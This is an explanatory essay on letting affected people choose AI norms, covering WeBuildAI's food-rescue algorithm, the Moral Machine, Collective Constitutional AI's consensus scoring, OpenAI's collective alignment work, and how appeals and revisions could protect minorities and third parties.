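Public institutions, such as councils, parliaments and courts, have authority over everyone on the pavement, including people who have never heard of the robot. Voters can remove the politicians who chose a bad norm, and courts can strike it down if it violates somebody's rights. But these institutions are slow, companies lobby them, and legislators know little about the daily routine of a particular care home.

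### A food charity builds its own algorithm

One of the most thorough tests of letting the people affected choose the norms took place at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from shops and caterers, which volunteers drive to shelters, food pantries and similar organisations. Dispatchers choose a recipient for each donation, and on a busy day one dispatcher may handle more than 100. They often chose whatever was convenient, and 20% of the organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity wanted an algorithm to suggest recipients, but somebody had to decide how much further a volunteer should drive to reach people in greater need.

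Over a year, Lee and colleagues worked with 23 participants: three staff, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers (one of them a couple who took part together) and six donors. The full process had four steps:

1. The participant looked at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which of each pair should get a donation. The descriptions covered factors such as travel time, the neighbourhood's poverty rate and the number of weeks since the last donation.
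2. A program found the weight for each factor that best reproduced these choices. A recipient's score was the sum of each factor's value multiplied by its weight.
3. The participant wrote a scoring rule by hand, giving points for each factor.
4. The researchers showed the participant both models without revealing which was which, along with cases where they disagreed. The participant then chose one.

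Of the fifteen participants who completed all the steps, ten chose the learned model and five chose their written rule. On 50 new pairs, the learned models matched the answers of 14 participants 83% of the time on average, compared with 78% for the written rules. This comparison is slightly biased towards the learned models, because many participants had trained them last. For the eight participants who left early, the algorithm used the models learned from their first session.

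How the researchers asked also influenced what people said they wanted. One staff member wrote a rule that favoured poorer areas, but when she chose between pairs of options, she favoured short journeys. She kept the model learned from her choices because she thought travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. A participant from a recipient organisation kept his written rule, although it matched only 76% of his answers and the learned model matched 90%. He thought policy should follow from principles rather than case-by-case reactions.

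### How the models vote

When a donation arrives, each participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the algorithm uses the Borda rule to combine the rankings. If there are *m* recipients, the one in position *k* of a ranking gets *m* − *k* points. With three recipients, the first gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets none.

All but one participant thought some groups should have more votes than others. On average, they gave the staff 46% of the votes, because the staff know the whole operation. The table shows these shares with invented rankings of recipients A, B and C, in which everyone in a group agrees.

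| Group | Votes | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | A, B, C |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | B, C, A |
| Volunteers | 19 | B, A, C |
| Donors | 11 | C, B, A |

Under the Borda rule, B wins with 143 points, ahead of A with 111 and C with 46. If the algorithm counted only first choices, A would win by 46 votes to 43, even though two groups put it last. The Borda rule therefore favours recipients that most groups can accept.

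It also tolerates mistakes, which matters because the models are wrong about their owners roughly one time in six. *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), a lecture by one of the WeBuildAI researchers, describes a proof that errors in the predicted rankings are unlikely to reverse the order of two options whose true scores are far apart.

The weights still gave the staff a great deal of power. Each staff member's model had about 15 votes, and each recipient organisation's model had 3.

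### What changed, and what the participants thought

Lee and colleagues ran the algorithm on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. The Gini coefficient here runs from 0 (perfectly equal) to 100.

| Measure | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 68 | 42 |
| Median donations per organisation | 2 | 4 |
| Share of donations going to the least-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
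| Median poverty rate in the recipient's area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

Choosing recipients at random spread donations more equally, with a Gini coefficient of 32, but did not direct food to poorer areas. The algorithm spread donations more evenly and sent more of them to people in need, without longer journeys. The real gain would probably have been smaller, because dispatchers had to deal with unanswered calls and refusals, whereas the simulation excluded only organisations that were closed or didn't take that type of food.

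Participants generally thought the process was fair and trusted the charity more because of it. One called the result "certainly more fair than somebody sitting at a desk" working it out alone. A staff member learned that some volunteers cared less about driving time than she had assumed. But one volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that the staff's models gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, although she still considered the algorithm fair. All these judgements come from a small group of people who had chosen to take part and had not yet seen the algorithm run the service.

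The people who eat the food did not take part. The charity had no contact details for them, and they generally didn't know how the food reached them, so staff at the recipient organisations spoke for them. Lee and colleagues planned to include them in a later version.

### What became of the algorithm

The charity's dispatchers now use a different tool, Suggested Nonprofits. Food Rescue Hero's *Harnessing data for fairer food distribution* credits research with Min Kyung Lee, who led the WeBuildAI study, for identifying the factors that matter. The tool removes organisations that are closed or can't accept the food, then gives a higher ranking to those that are nearby or haven't received a donation recently. The description doesn't mention participants' models or votes, so the charity appears to have kept some of the factors and dropped the voting.

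The two factors that move an organisation up the list are those the staff's models weighted most heavily. Food Rescue Hero says it left out food insecurity because data are missing for some of the areas where its partners work. The tool therefore ranks organisations much as the staff would have, and leaves out the needs that worried the volunteer.

It may still have made the distribution fairer. According to Ridge, in *People over algorithms*, the quarter of sites that had been receiving the fewest rescues now receive twice as many as before the tool's launch. This figure comes from the organisation itself and has no comparison group, and some sites with unusually few donations would have recovered without the tool.

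Volunteers can also keep influencing the service through their feedback. *RescueLens* (2025) describes a language-model tool that has sorted this feedback for 412 Food Rescue since May 2025. Every month, the charity receives suggestions for rewriting directions and a ranked list of donors and recipients. This helps the charity notice problems but gives volunteers no vote on who gets the food.

### A poll of millions

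Interviewing everybody for hours is impossible when a machine serves a whole country. The best-known attempt to ask large numbers of people is the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) analysed almost 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. Visitors strongly favoured people over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old, although the preference for the young was weaker in many Asian countries.

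These answers are evidence of people's intuitions, but they don't give anyone the authority to turn those intuitions into rules. The visitors were self-selected and disproportionately young men. They also favoured people of high social status over those of low status, a preference no public authority could adopt as a rule for rescue. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German government had already rejected choosing between victims by age or other personal features. Lee and colleagues add that answers to hypothetical dilemmas are difficult to turn into working technology. Visitors to the website also could not propose a rule, hear an argument against it or ask why the brakes had failed.

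### A constitution drafted by the public

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, let people propose rules as well as vote on them. The project, by Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but excluded anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), participants were invited to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, which the researchers cut to 275 by removing duplicates and anything offensive, unclear or irrelevant.

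To prevent a majority from simply outvoting everyone else, Huang and colleagues used a program to sort the participants into groups that voted alike. It found two groups, one almost twice the size of the other. Each statement then received a score:

GAC = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

GAC stands for "group-aware consensus", and each P is the estimated chance that a random member of that group agrees. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. A statement supported by 86% of each group scores 0.74. A statement supported by 98% of the large group and 62% of the small one also has 86% support overall, but it scores only 0.61. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the first statement enters the constitution.

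*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. That is partly unfair, because the score lets a large dissenting group block a principle. But it does not let a minority add a principle that others don't want. The score also protects only the groups that the program finds, so a minority of 2% spread across both groups would barely affect it.

The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one written by the public and one by Anthropic. The two documents shared about half of their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in all nine categories tested, and the two models did about equally well in language and mathematics. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely either model followed its constitution.

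Participants voted on each principle separately, so they never decided what should happen when two principles conflict. They also didn't discuss the statements with one another. The researchers made some choices for them, such as removing "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because the chatbot couldn't report anything. A care robot with an email account could report illegal activity, and the people around it would have strong views about whether it should.

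### Did public input change a deployed system?

According to Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, the exercise added one principle for the models released in March 2024, an instruction to be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. Anthropic credits this principle with reducing stereotype bias. Most of the other principles were the same as in May 2023.

For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to rank four possible replies to each of several prompts, then compared their rankings with those of a model told to apply the company's Model Spec. The rankings agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced how it read the Spec, so the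 80% may partly reflect that training.

Researchers and a reasoning model turned the disagreements into proposals, and OpenAI's internal reviewers adopted some, postponed some and rejected others. The company published lists of the changes it did and didn't adopt, and said the adopted ones would appear in the next version of the Spec. This is good evidence that participants influenced the document, but not that they changed how the deployed models behave. The researchers did not check the final proposals with participants, and OpenAI can still reverse the changes in later versions.

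Lee and colleagues distinguish direct participation, in which people's input goes straight into the final algorithm, from mediated participation, in which an organisation listens and then decides. WeBuildAI used direct participation, while the Anthropic and OpenAI projects used mediated participation. Mediated participation is often sensible, since a thousand people ranking replies can't foresee every risk, but it leaves the company in charge. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) also finds that the field has no shared principles for what participation should involve, so a company can use the word for either a vote or a survey that it is free to ignore.

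### Changing the institutions as well

Better surveys would not help if the organisation running the machine had the wrong goals. In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman and colleagues argue that an AI system can do exactly what its operator wants and still harm people. They describe how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes "engagement" in a recommender system, daily active users in the company's reports and quarterly revenue in the market. A care home's managers might similarly reduce a lonely resident's wish for company to minutes of contact with a robot, and the robot could meet its target while the resident stayed lonely.

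Edelman and colleagues therefore propose to reform AI systems and institutions together. Besides distorted incentives, they blame two other failures. People find it hard to express goals they share. For example, debates about schools can focus on test scores because nobody has stated what else education is for. Democratic institutions also take years to renegotiate rules, while technology changes much faster.

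The proposal requires more than collecting preferences, because a preference records what someone chose but not why. Suppose one group in a town ranks free speech above content moderation, and another does the reverse. A system that stores only rankings can count how many people are on each side. If it also records that one side cares about finding the truth and the other about human dignity, people can debate those reasons and may find a rule that serves both. Edelman and colleagues also consider constitutions written in ordinary language inadequate, because they have no structure for separating values from slogans or for applying a vague principle to a new case.

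The proposed alternative, "thick models of value", would separate what people care about on reflection from habits, addictions and passing fashions. The models would represent shared norms as well as individual wishes, and apply the reasons behind a value to new situations. For example, an assistant might find out that a user who asks about health wants vitality and joy, not the longest possible life. The proposed uses include AI systems that negotiate on people's behalf, markets that reward what people find meaningful, and regulators that can adjust rules in real time.

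The diagnosis is more convincing than the remedy, which the proposal describes as mostly theoretical, with few working examples. Somebody also has to decide which wishes count as values and which as addictions. Edelman and colleagues reply that any method of interpreting preferences makes such judgements, usually without stating them. That is true, but it means that thick models still need a legitimate procedure for choosing norms.

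Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest the more modest aim of having many AI systems that each follow norms negotiated for their own role, instead of one system aligned with humanity's combined preferences. Different groups of people could then choose the norms for a food charity, a care home and a city's pavements.

### What appeals and revisions can fix

Even a well-designed vote can leave a minority with a norm that harms it. Voting again won't help if the majority hasn't changed its mind. A right of appeal can help only if the people hearing the appeal can apply rights that the majority can't override. A Muslim visitor who objects to a robot's rule about uncovered faces needs a court or an equality regulator, because a committee of the colleagues who chose the rule would probably confirm it.

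Periodic revision is most useful for cases that nobody foresaw. OpenAI's participants ranked replies without weighing one principle against another, so someone who favoured a permissive reply about erotica did not have to consider children's safety. The food charity's participants chose among a fixed set of factors, none of which could represent a shelter that fills up on a rainy night. Ridge gives this as an example of knowledge that dispatchers have and an algorithm lacks. A dispatcher can correct the suggestion that evening, and a later revision can add the missing factor. A rescue robot has no dispatcher, so its norms need review after every serious incident as well as on a fixed date. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the Spec as an evolving document with a process for changing individual parts, but the company decides when to use that process.

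Third parties are harder to include. The woman on the pavement was not the robot's user, so nobody would have invited her to a meeting of its customers. An appeal would help her if anyone the robot affects can bring one and the robot displays a name and phone number. It would not help the food charity's clients, who don't know that an algorithm influences what they receive. The charity would have to seek them out at each revision, for example by interviewing them at the food pantry. Until it does, the eight participants from recipient organisations are their only representatives.

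Neither remedy works against a company that is free to ignore the result. Its own staff can reject an appeal, and it can use a revision to remove a norm that the public chose. Publishing the results makes this more embarrassing. Huang and colleagues and OpenAI both released their data, so outsiders can compare what people asked for with what they got. Only a binding commitment would go further. A city that licenses delivery robots could make the pavement norm a condition of the licence, let residents revise it every two years, and send appeals to someone the manufacturer doesn't employ.
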